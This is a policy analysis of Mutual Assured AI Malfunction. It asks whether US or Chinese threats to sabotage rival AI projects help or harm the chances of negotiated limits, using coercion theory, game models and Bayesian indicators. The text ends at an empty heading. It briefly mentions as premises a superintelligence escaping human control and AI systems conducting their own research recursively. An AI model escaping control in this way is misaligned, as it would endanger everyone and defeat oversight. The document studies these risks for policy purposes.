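# Early signs that deterrence against AI projects is helping or harming the prospects for negotiated limits

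## Threats against AI projects and the talks they might affect

Deterrence against AI projects means threatening to disrupt a rival's AI development so that the rival avoids the most dangerous kinds. Strategists began to debate the idea widely in 2025, mostly with the United States and China in mind, because companies in those two countries build most of the strongest AI systems. Supporters expect such threats to push governments towards negotiated limits, meaning agreed restrictions on AI development or use, whether or not they are set out in a treaty. Critics expect a threatened government to hide and fortify its projects and abandon talks. Outsiders could observe much of this behavior long before anyone signs an agreement or gives up on one.

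Superintelligence is usually defined as AI that vastly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a government has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival can control it. A rival that keeps control could gain weapons and defenses good enough to upset the nuclear balance, while a system that escapes control would endanger everybody. A government that believes this will want to stop the project before it finishes, which gives it a motive to make threats.

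*Superintelligence Strategy* describes its greatest concern as an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves, each generation designing the next. It gives the example of one AI that does world-class research at a hundred times human pace and is then copied 10,000 times. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. This matters for deterrence because a lead of a few months, which a rival could ordinarily tolerate, might become impossible for the rival to close.

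### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and his co-authors derive from these premises Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a condition in which rivals respond to any state's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, but MAIM threatens preemption rather than retaliation after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, explains that a rival would disable the project while it is still under way, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear program. It argues that the threat can deter even if the victim could never prove who carried out the sabotage.

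*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reduces the deterrence argument to three claims, each depending on the one before. First, China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Second, China will therefore act against the American project. Third, the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. If all three hold, the United States does not build superintelligence alone, and the safest likely path is for both countries to advance slowly together with the threat still in place. The three claims are less likely to hold together than any one is alone. To take invented numbers, someone who gives each claim a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all three about a 34% chance.

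In this version, the United States is under threat because it is ahead. In 2026, however, most public talk of strikes has come from Americans discussing Chinese data centers. MAIM applies to both countries, so its effects could appear in either.

The proposal places possible interventions on an escalation ladder, from espionage to covert interference, open interference, physical attacks and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They want each side to understand the ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited intervention for the start of a war. They also claim that MAIM already describes the current situation, because the largest AI projects are easy to find and hard to defend.

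That claim depends on conditions that could change. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Barnett and Scher (2025) examine a similar scenario that they call Threat of Sabotage. They argue that it stays stable only while states can see into and interfere with each other's projects. Security at the leading projects would have to keep out terrorists and criminals but not a rival's intelligence service. They judge that this scenario would carry less risk of losing control of AI than continued light regulation, but more risk of war.

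MAIM connects with diplomacy through verification, meaning ways for one party to check that another keeps to an agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. The threatened state has a reason to accept, because an inspection can show that a data center only runs consumer services. The threatening state also gains, since it no longer has to rely on spies alone to decide whether to act. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system might do some of the inspecting on site and report only whether the facility complies, which would protect trade secrets. Over time, states could supplement espionage with shared inspections, and sabotage by one side with jointly held off-switches.

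Hendrycks and Khoja describe this as a natural route to cooperation and doubt that states would hurry to adopt verification without such pressure. But a threat gives its target a reason to comply only if the target believes that compliance will prevent the threatened harm. Barnett and Scher leave open how rivals would move from mutual threats to a verified agreement, though they suggest credible promises of non-aggression or a sharing of benefits as possible ways. Hendrycks and Khoja also concede that building superintelligence is not yet widely seen as a grave escalation, so a government that threatened sabotage today could not count on others to see the threat as legitimate. Critics have raised other objections, including that rivals cannot observe each other's progress well enough, which is the theme of AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*.

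### What negotiated limits could cover

The most modest proposals involve only communication. On December 5, 2026, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, told a conference in Doha that Western countries and China could agree on crisis hotlines, incident reporting, and testing and evaluation while disagreeing about much else (Pearl, 2026, *U.K. Spy Chief Calls For AI ‘Crisis Hotlines’ With China*). Hendrycks and colleagues suggest two somewhat more demanding measures. One is a shared ban on publishing the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of any AI with the skills of an expert virologist. The other is an understanding that neither side will fortify its largest data centers against attack, modeled on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses.

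At the far end stands a halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also from MIRI, drafted an agreement that the United States and China would lead. It measures the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the run performs:

| Size of training run | Rule under the draft |
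|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

The upper threshold is low. By the paper's figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the draft would forbid new training runs on the scale of a model that was already public in 2025. It would also ban some research outright. The paper acknowledges that the political will for such a deal does not exist.

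The need for verification grows along this range. Neither side gives up any capability by setting up a hotline, and a government that misuses it mostly damages its own credibility. A halt needs more verification because both sides forgo something that becomes more valuable if the other cheats. Hendrycks and colleagues call an unverified moratorium "toothless" because each side would fear the other's secret work and carry on. Scher and colleagues also make verification central because the parties do not trust each other. Their method relies on compute, the chips and data centers that train and run AI models. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which inspectors could in principle locate, count and monitor. Inspections may, however, expose sensitive information.

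The two camps overlap, since the MIRI draft also provides for disrupting forbidden projects if sanctions and other pressure fail. The draft calls for negotiating the limits first and keeping coercion for enforcement, whereas MAIM's proponents expect coercion to help produce the limits.

### Why early signs matter

This is a factual dispute about whether a threat of sabotage makes a rival more or less willing to negotiate. Waiting to see how the talks end would be a poor way to settle it. Scher and colleagues warn that AI chips will spread, supply-chain bottlenecks will loosen and AI research may speed itself up, and that each of these becomes more likely the longer an agreement is delayed. Some possible developments would make reliable monitoring impossible. If threats are harming the talks and a government learns this only in ten years, it may no longer be able to verify any limits.

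Even after the outcome is known, it might be hard to tell whether deterrence helped. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using MAIM to hold off dangerous projects for some years while verification matures. If no dangerous project appeared in those years, deterrence might have worked, but superintelligence might also have been harder to build than people thought, or someone might have been building it in secret. A treaty would be ambiguous too, since a frightening accident could lead to one without any help from threats.

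Early signs are also useful because a government can soften a threat or add an assurance while its rival is still talking, but can do much less after the rival has moved its computing underground.

Some early signs are hard to interpret because supporters and critics of deterrence read them in opposite ways. If a rival hardens its AI projects (makes them harder to damage or break into) and refuses transparency, Hendrycks and Khoja would take this as confirmation of its belligerent intentions. A critic would see it as a normal response to being threatened.

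### Is sabotage anyone's policy?

Neither the American nor the Chinese government appears to have declared sabotage of AI projects as a policy. The people who discuss it most openly are still asking governments to adopt it. The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy group attached to Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, urged policymakers to "put this strategy into action". On August 27, 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at human level across a wide variety of tasks. One of its nine recommendations is to run an exercise exploring when and how the United States might intervene against a Chinese AGI project, which suggests that the government had not already announced when it would do so. Another is to open diplomatic channels on AI with China, whose leader had discussed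 the subject with the American president that May.

News coverage spread the proposal's idea of military strikes. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, put the prospect of attacks on Chinese data centers in the headline. The same day, a news site for overseas Chinese readers published a hostile commentary, 华侨网's *"鲁莽至极"，美智库竟提议"军事打击"中国数据中心* (2026), whose title calls the idea extremely reckless. The commentary grants that a think tank's report is not a US government decision, but argues that open discussion of strikes still poisons the atmosphere. The site labels the article as its author's personal opinion, so it is weak evidence of what Beijing thinks. It does show how a proposal can have some of the effects of a threat without any official adopting it.

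Nobody outside the two governments can rule out undeclared plans. *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026) describes an AI strategy memorandum that the US defense secretary signed in January 2026. The memorandum refers to an "AI arms race" and has a classified annex. But the phrase occurs in a passage about replacing software components quickly, and a classified annex is evidence of secrecy more than of any particular plan.

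Chinese officials do voice suspicion of American sabotage. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) reports that on the day the CNAS report appeared, the foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian accused the US National Security Agency of having planted the means to disrupt China's national time service. Lin was responding to an American announcement about hacking platforms that, according to Washington, Chinese state hackers had used against US infrastructure. Each government thus already accuses the other of preparing or attempting attacks on important networks, though neither accusation singles out AI projects. On AI itself, Beijing's public line has been cooperative. In *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (Global Times, 2026), another ministry spokesperson answers a charge that Chinese firms had copied American models by calling for more cooperation between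 the two countries.

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East during a war with the United States and Israel. Iranian state media justified the strike on the one in Bahrain by saying it supported American military and intelligence operations, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). The attack supports MAIM's premise that data centers are exposed, but not the further claim that a state will attack one to stop an AI from being built.

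The United States applies export controls to China, which require a license to sell certain goods abroad or forbid the sale. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department extended these controls with a rule that covers Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries' data centers, which CNAS experts have analyzed. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, also favors export controls, but to keep AI chips away from terrorists and small pariah states, whereas the American controls target the other superpower.

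A rival should respond differently to sabotage threats than to chip controls. A MAIM-style sabotage threat is supposed to lapse if the target avoids certain projects, and it works best if nobody ever carries it out. Chip controls are already in force, and they bind Chinese companies that have no plans for an intelligence recursion along with any that do. They do harm now and offer little in return for restraint. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that US-China competition, in which American policy aims to slow Chinese developers, has impeded work on an international safety framework. If that is right, it counts against the pressure already being applied, but it applies to sabotage threats only by analogy. Those threats could impede talks more or less than chip controls do, because a threat of attack is more frightening than a license requirement but also easier for a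 government to withdraw.

Five kinds of behavior could provide evidence of how China and the United States are responding. Compute siting covers where companies and governments put their data centers, how widely they spread them and how heavily they protect them. Secrecy covers what researchers publish, which models companies release and who may travel. Unofficial dialogue includes Track II talks, in which experts or former officials of rival states explore ideas that their governments are not ready to endorse. Official channels and disclosure include the line for warnings about AI incidents that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up, and what either side is willing to report through it. Trade retaliation consists of countermeasures, which are trade or legal penalties that a state announces in reply to another state's restriction. Because the state usually names the restriction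 it is answering, countermeasures are the easiest of these signs to attribute, and most of the evidence they provide concerns export controls.

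## What theories of coercion predict

Coercion is the use of threats to change what somebody else does. Political scientists divide it into deterrence, which aims to keep the target from doing something, and compellence, which aims to make the target do something. MAIM involves both, because a state could threaten sabotage to deter a rival from pursuing an intelligence recursion and use the same threat to compel the rival to let inspectors into its data centers. The hope that threats will bring negotiated limits depends mostly on compellence.

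Compellence often fails. Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025) cites three counts of American threats, which put their success rate at 18%, 29% and 31%, and a broader count in which stronger states achieved their compellent aims 36% of the time. These figures come from older disputes over other matters, so they are a rough guide at best, but they suggest that a government strong enough to carry out a threat should not assume the threat will work.

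### Three views of the threats

Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation". They observe that wary rivals are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless somebody can detect violations and stop them. Inspections would detect violations, and sabotage could stop them. The threat of sabotage is also meant to make inspections worth accepting. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat to help somewhat even against a rival that races anyway, because the rival must spend money on protection that it could have spent on research.

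Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) respond to the objection that it is dangerous by arguing that most of the danger comes from the AI race itself. They expect intelligence agencies to spy on foreign AI projects and prepare to disrupt them whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, so they think the proposal only adds structure to hostility that would exist anyway. One of the main disagreements in the debate is whether an open threat would frighten a rival much more than its own analysts' warnings already do. If it would, MAIM creates some of the fear it is supposed to manage.

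MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) finds that the argument about leverage is circular. A government needs to see whether its rival has crossed a red line before it can credibly threaten to respond, but it is supposed to gain that visibility by making the threat. It could avoid this problem by threatening ordinary data centers or targets unrelated to AI, but that would look like blackmail, which states have reason to resist. Hendrycks and Khoja have a partial answer, since they think security at most AI companies is lax enough for a capable state to learn what it needs by spying. Spying would reveal less as security improves, so the circularity would then matter more.

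Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued in a March 2025 essay for the think tank RAND that threats against AI projects do harm. Mazarr (2026) quotes and extends the essay in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Nobody can say exactly when a rival's AI becomes dangerous, so each government would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia" and would sometimes misread what it saw. They warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A state that finished its superintelligence before the attack came could also block the attack, which gives states a reason to work quickly and secretly. Mazarr also endorsed a summary of the argument that he had asked ChatGPT to write, which adds that threats of disruption may encourage secrecy and arms racing.

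Mazarr also doubts that the threat is credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A threat too weak to stop a project can still be destabilizing if it alarms the project's owners enough that they hide it.

The case for promising restraint depends largely on how quickly superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects many small, uneven steps that never give one country a sudden monopoly, and therefore recommends that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Mazarr admits that such promises would not be enough alone because the two governments trust each other so little, and emphasizes resilience more, including dispersed and hardened computing. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favor making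 the American AI industry more resilient. If a recursion came quickly instead, as Hendrycks and Khoja fear, the lagging country would take a very large risk by promising restraint.

A third possibility is that the threats have little effect. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* compares MAIM with nuclear deterrence and finds that MAIM lacks most of the useful features. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a country can advance in steps too small to justify a war. A rival may miss the progress or fail to grasp what it means. Sabotage might only delay the project, and it risks retaliation. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A government that considers these problems may decide that its rival is bluffing, and would then have little reason either to negotiate under the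 threat or to prepare for an attack.

Two chapters of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) give this view some support. James Fearon argues that a nuclear-armed state can respond to coercion by raising the risk of nuclear war, if it cares enough about what is at stake. Karl Mueller notes that Chinese leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first and then copy it, in which case they would not want to sabotage anything.

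Delaney's own estimate leaves room for some effect. The IAPS analysis, which Delaney wrote later, gives its three claims chances of 70%, 60% and 60%, counting the second as true only if China delays the American project by at least six months. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that the whole dynamic slows AI by at least six months. But this forecast covers only the pace of AI, and threats could spoil or speed up negotiations without slowing AI at all.

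### Why a threat needs an assurance

A threat works by giving its target a choice. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1966 that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it also implies "And if you stop I won't". Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, start from this passage and complain that later scholars studied the threat at length but mostly neglected the promise.

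Simple arithmetic shows why the promise matters. Suppose that complying would cost a government G, and that an attack would cost it H. It puts the chance of an attack at d if it defies the demand and at k if it complies. Defiance then costs it d × H on average, while compliance costs G + k × H. Compliance is cheaper only if

(d − k) × H > G

The government cares about how much complying would reduce the probability of an attack. If it expects the attack whether or not it complies, it will not comply, however terrible the attack would be.

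As an invented example, let G be 10 and H be 40. A government expects a 60% chance of attack if it defies the threat and a 10% chance if it complies. Complying lowers its expected harm by 20 and means giving up 10, so it complies. The threatening state then builds up its forces. The government now expects a 90% chance of attack after defiance, but the buildup also looks like preparation for an attack that will come anyway, so it expects a 70% chance even after compliance. Complying now lowers its expected harm by only 8, so it refuses, even though it finds the threat more believable than before.

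Cebul and colleagues argue that power regularly makes a state's threats more credible and its assurances less so, and that a strong state can offset this only with a record of leaving alone those who complied. They tested the idea on a nationally representative sample of Americans, who read about an imaginary dispute in which China made demands of the United States, with China's relative power and past restraint varied between versions. Respondents found China's threats more credible and its assurances less credible when it was more powerful, and a record of restraint made the assurances more credible. They were more willing to accept the demands when they believed both the threats and the assurances. The experiment shows that Americans reason this way when they are the target, but it is weak evidence of how Chinese leaders would react to an American threat, because the respondents were ordinary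 citizens with nothing at stake.

The historical cases are more realistic but harder to interpret. Muammar al-Gadhafi gave up Libya's nuclear program in 2003 after repeatedly seeking and receiving assurances that the United States would not press for regime change. In 2011 the United States intervened against him, arguably breaking its word. Iraq's foreign minister Tariq Aziz told United Nations weapons inspectors that Iraq had no guarantee against attack whether or not it met their demands. Aziz had an interest in saying so, but this is the complaint we would expect from a government that no longer saw a gap between the consequences of complying and refusing.

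Schelling thought assurances were harder to give in compellence than in deterrence. A state that deters can show restraint by continuing to do nothing. If China doesn't start a recursion, each month without sabotage makes the American promise more credible. But to open its data centers, China must trust that the United States won't use what the inspectors learn to choose targets. So the part of MAIM that is supposed to lead to negotiated limits also needs the most assurance.

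What a government does to make its threat credible undermines its promise not to punish a target that complies. Pauly calls this trade-off the assurance dilemma and gives three reasons why a compliant target may still expect punishment, with a remedy for each. This report adds the AI examples.

| Why the target expects punishment anyway | Example from AI | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| It faces several demands at once | China renounces a recursion, but the United States still threatens it over cyberattacks | Attach a separate punishment to each demand, so that partial compliance brings partial relief |
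| Several states or factions can punish it | The White House promises restraint, but Congress or an ally does not | Show control over those who might spoil the deal |
| Complying reveals information that invites new threats | An inspection exposes a project nobody knew about | Tell the target what one already knows |

The remedies are also signs to look for. An American official who said which penalties would end if China accepted inspections would be separating the demands. Such assurances are uncommon. Pauly counted threats and assurances in the American National Security Strategies published since 1987 and found, on average, thirteen times as many threats as assurances.

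Assurances may not always be necessary. Kydd and McManus (2015), in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, built a model in which threats are widely useful because they help a state get a better deal within the range that both sides prefer to war. A state in the model needs assurances only when war would break out without them. The United States and China are probably not in that position over AI today, but they might be if each believed that the other was about to sabotage it. Pauly adds that an assurance can work without being perfectly credible, since conceding always involves some risk.

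### Signals a rival can believe

A promise not to attack a rival that complies tells the rival little, because a government that planned to attack would say the same. Fearon argued in the 1990s that such a message becomes informative when the sender accepts a cost that an insincere sender would not. The sender can sink costs, by bearing them in advance, or tie its hands, by arranging to bear them later if it breaks its word. A government that halts an expensive training run during talks has sunk a cost. One that announces a date for foreign inspectors to enter a named data center has tied its hands, because turning them away would be embarrassing. Threats become credible in the same way, so a costly signal can also make matters worse by convincing the rival that sabotage is coming.

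In a 1970 book, Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. A signal is a statement or gesture whose meaning is set by convention, so a dishonest actor can send it as easily as an honest one. An index is behavior that observers believe because it seems tied to what the actor can do or intends to do. A ministry's announcement that a data center only runs consumer services is a signal. The site's electricity use and the chips it contains are indices, because training a very large model requires both electricity and chips. But an index loses value once the actor knows that others are watching it. A developer could, for example, split the work among several sites so that no site's power use stands out. Official statements are mostly signals, siting decisions are mostly indices, and the choice of whom to send to an unofficial meeting is a mix of the two.

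Andrew Kydd applied costly signaling to reassurance. He argued that a state that wants to be trusted should make a gesture large enough that an untrustworthy state would not risk it, but small enough that a trustworthy one would. Admitting inspectors to one major computing cluster might be about the right size, because a government planning a secret recursion there would refuse. It would prove much less if the government had a hidden second cluster.

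The understanding against fortifying large data centers that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose would be a different kind of gesture, because it would leave the data centers vulnerable. In a chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Mueller accepts that vulnerability can reassure a rival but lists several difficulties. The rival must believe that it could do enough damage to matter. American AI computing has many redundant parts and belongs to several private companies, so the government could not easily make it vulnerable enough. A state cannot maximize both protection and vulnerability, so any protection it adds against terrorists or thieves takes away some reassurance. Mueller also warns that foreign audiences will pick out whatever confirms their suspicions, so a few restrained gestures may change little.

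Another problem for the leading country is that its rival fears what it will do after it succeeds. According to the IAPS analysis, it is hard to imagine any promise that would bind the United States once superintelligence had freed it from outside pressure. One idea is for the AI's specifications to forbid it from helping to overthrow foreign governments and require it to block attempts to build a successor without that ban. Delaney suspects that the United States would not want to constrain itself that much. If so, even a well-designed promise not to sabotage would leave China with a reason to race.

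### RAND's models of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race as a game between two identical countries. Each chooses, without knowing the other's choice, either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one country develops AGI first and gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than 50%. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as losing control of the system.

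If the rival keeps to the baseline pace, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) in expected payoff and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country accelerates whatever it expects the other to do, although both would be better off if neither did. If c is larger, the game is a coordination game, in which either mutual restraint or mutual acceleration is stable once both countries expect it.

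This model doesn't include sabotage, but sabotage is easy to add as an extra loss. The table uses invented values (A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.25) and shows what one country can expect. The sabotage columns keep c at 1 and set the damage from sabotage at 1.5.

| Own pace / rival's pace | No sabotage, c = 1 | No sabotage, c = 3 | Sabotage only of countries that accelerate | Sabotage of both countries regardless |
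|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline / baseline | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Accelerated / baseline | 7 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Baseline / accelerated | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Accelerated / accelerated | 5 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

With c at 1 and no sabotage, a country gains by accelerating against a restrained rival, because its payoff is 7 instead of 6. Sabotage aimed only at countries that accelerate cuts that 7 to 5.5, which makes mutual restraint stable. If countries are sabotaged whether or not they accelerate, accelerating is again the better choice (5.5 against 4.5), and both countries do worse than they would without sabotage. This is a simple example of the assurance problem. Mutual acceleration remains stable even when sabotage is aimed only at countries that accelerate, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate still does better by accelerating too (3.5 against 3). To hold back, it would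 need some way of knowing that its rival was also holding back, which is why Abraham and colleagues stress verification.

In a repeated version of the game, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and they benefit from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and steady development brings more benefit than rushing. Countries can also punish cheating by accelerating permanently, provided they can detect it. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, a belief that AGI is close makes restraint harder to sustain. Relations might therefore worsen in the next few years because both governments come to expect AGI sooner, and an observer could easily blame deterrent threats instead.

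*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a game where each can sabotage the other. The simplest version is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but both countries end up choosing sabotage. The competition gets worse if an AGI breakthrough could yield "wonder weapons", if the countries play repeatedly, or if one can strike first. Adding shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control, could make cooperation possible.

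Repetition can support restraint in the model by Abraham and colleagues but makes things worse in Root's. In both models, countries become more willing to cooperate as they come to fear the technology more and value winning less. Neither model gives MAIM much support. Root's result supports the forecast by MAIM's proponents that rivals will want to sabotage each other, but in that model the sabotage happens, whereas MAIM is supposed to work by making it unnecessary. The models are also of limited use to MAIM's critics. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and the same view of the risks, so their model cannot account for the misperception that worries Mazarr.

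### Predictions for the five kinds of signs

Each view implies predictions about the five kinds of behavior, though its proponents have not listed them. The "helps" column assumes that the threat comes with a credible assurance. Without one, the arithmetic above supports the "harms" column, so each view could be right about different threats. Hendrycks and Khoja allow that a rival may resist until the threatening state has escalated somewhat, so early resistance is not strong evidence against their view. A sign is weak evidence when two or more views predict it, and the last column marks these cases.

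| Kind of sign | Threats help | Threats harm | Threats have no effect | Where the predictions coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute siting | Large projects stay in a few visible places; governments discuss keeping them exposed | Projects move to more, better protected or hidden sites | Companies follow cheap power, land and chips | Helps and no effect: large sites in plain view |
| Secrecy | Governments open the most dangerous work to agreed checks and keep ordinary trade secrets | Less publishing, tighter travel rules and more concealed projects | Secrecy follows commercial rivalry and fear of theft | Harms and no effect: secrecy can rise under both |
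| Unofficial dialogue | Talks move on to red lines, inspections and assurances | Technical experts withdraw, or meetings stop after threats | Meetings follow the general state of relations | Helps and harms: participants raise sabotage as a topic |
| Official channels and disclosure | Governments report incidents and go on to negotiate verification | Governments leave the channel idle or use it for accusations, and withhold what could expose a weakness | Governments report accidents that worry both sides, and go no further | Helps and no effect: some reports of accidents |
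| Trade retaliation | Governments trade countermeasures away as part of a deal on limits | New countermeasures follow sabotage threats and cite them | Countermeasures follow export controls and cite those | All three: countermeasures continue while export controls do |

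## How to judge whether a sign is informative

Several of these predictions coincide, so an observer needs a way to judge how informative a predicted sign is. Intelligence agencies face a similar problem when deciding whether foreign troops near a border are preparing to attack or only exercising, and their analysts have written a good deal about how to handle it.

Richards Heuer's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (ACH), a chapter of the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), compares the analyst's problem to a doctor's. A high temperature shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness, because many illnesses cause fever. In Heuer's method, the analyst lists all the reasonable explanations, then takes one piece of evidence at a time, judges how well it fits each explanation, and discards it if it fits them all equally well. Heuer designed the method for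 analysts who pick a favorite explanation and collect support for it without noticing that most of that support also fits the other explanations.

### Five tests

An indicator is something observable whose presence or absence changes how likely an explanation is. Five tests cover most of the problems an indicator can have.

| Test | What it measures | A sign that does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | How much more probable the sign is under one explanation than under another | More secrecy, which commercial rivalry also produces |
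| Earliness | How long before the outcome the sign appears | The formal end of talks |
| Visibility | How reliably outsiders can see the sign | A change of plan inside a classified project |
| Resistance to faking | How hard it is to stage or hide the sign | A statement of goodwill |
| Base rate | How often the sign appears in ordinary times, whatever the threats | A postponed meeting between officials |

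The likelihood ratio is the usual measure of how well a sign separates two explanations. It is the probability of the sign under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* (1972), the CIA analyst Zlotnick gives the example of troops deploying to a border. If the deployment is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, the ratio is 2. A sign with a ratio of 1 does not help in choosing between the two explanations.

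Signs are more useful when they appear early, because decision-makers need time to choose a response and carry it out. The National Intelligence University (2024) includes earliness among seven principles of warning for this reason.

How visible a sign is depends partly on what the observer already believes. Zlotnick observed that analysts judge a report's accuracy partly by whether they already believe what it implies. In 1962, an analyst who thought the Soviet Union would never be foolish enough to ship missiles to Cuba would tend to doubt refugees who claimed to have seen them. A critic of deterrence might likewise accept a blurry satellite image of a tunnel that a supporter would dismiss.

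Heuer suggested rating each piece of evidence for how easily somebody could conceal or fake it, and for how much they would want to. A threatened government has a motive to appear to be walking away from talks, because this may get the threat withdrawn, while the officials who made the threat will want to present any meeting as a success.

The likelihood ratio already includes the base rate, since a sign that often appears for other reasons is probable even if the threats have no effect. The base rate gets its own test because observers can sometimes measure it from past records and often forget to.

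In 1981 Soviet intelligence services began a program called RYAN to detect preparations for a surprise American nuclear attack (Fischer 1997). The KGB's catalogue eventually listed 292 indicators (Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, *Forecasting Nuclear War*). Some were sensible, such as activity around the aircraft that would carry the president during a nuclear war. Others had high base rates, such as large military exercises, which NATO held regularly. According to the Nuclear Museum, KGB officers in London also had to watch for changes in the number of lit windows at night and in the price of donated blood, although Britain did not pay its blood donors. According to the double agent Oleg Gordievsky, officers had to report alarming signs even when they doubted them, and Moscow responded by demanding more. A government that told its analysts to look for signs that threats were ruining AI talks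 would probably also receive many alarming reports.

### Bayes' rule and an invented example

Bayes' rule shows how far a sign should change an observer's mind:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

H is an explanation and E is the sign. P(H), the prior, is the probability the observer gave the explanation before seeing the sign, and P(E | H) is the probability of the sign if the explanation is true. P(E) is the overall probability of the sign, which is the sum of P(H) × P(E | H) over every explanation. To compare two explanations, the observer can multiply their prior odds by the likelihood ratio.

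The explanations must be mutually exclusive, as Schweitzer emphasizes in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*. Threats could help talks in one way and harm them in another, so "helps", "harms" and "no effect" here refer to the net effect on the chance of negotiated limits within a fixed period, such as two years.

The numbers in this example are invented. An observer starts with a 25% chance that threats are helping, 25% that they are harming and 50% that they have no effect. The observer then learns that the rival is building underground sites for AI computing. Governments protect computing for many reasons, so the observer puts the chance of such construction at 40% if threats help, 60% if they harm and 50% if they have no effect. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching chance gives 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, which add up to 0.50. Dividing each result by 0.50 gives new probabilities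 of 20%, 30% and 50%.

Suppose the observer had instead seen one government send a warning through the incident channel, the planned US-China line for AI incidents, and get no answer.

| | Threats help | Threats harm | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Chance of new underground sites | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Estimate after the sites alone | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Chance of an unanswered message | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
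| Estimate after the message alone | 8% | 46% | 46% |

Underground construction barely changes the estimates, even though it sounds ominous. Schweitzer's article gives a similar example from the 1970s, when Israel's finance minister described the economy as one of war and scarcity. An analyst who thought his remark was 99% likely if Israel was planning to attack Syria, and 80% likely if it was not, would raise the probability of an attack only from 10% to 12%.

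The unanswered message is much stronger evidence. It is six times as likely if threats harm as if they help, and it nearly rules out that they are helping. But it is only twice as likely if threats harm as if they have no effect. Since "no effect" started out twice as probable as "harms", the two are now equally probable. Even a strong sign that talks are going badly may therefore not show that the threats are to blame.

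The result also depends heavily on how often governments ignore such messages for ordinary reasons. If that base rate were 25% rather than 15%, the estimate for harm would be 35% and the estimate for no effect would be 59%. The true rate is unknown because the channel is too new to have a record.

Observers should be suspicious of very large likelihood ratios. *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses* (2026) finds that these tend to come from models that are too simple and ignore the possibility of unreliable data. An estimate of zero is worse, because no later evidence could raise the explanation's probability above zero.

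### Do the numbers help?

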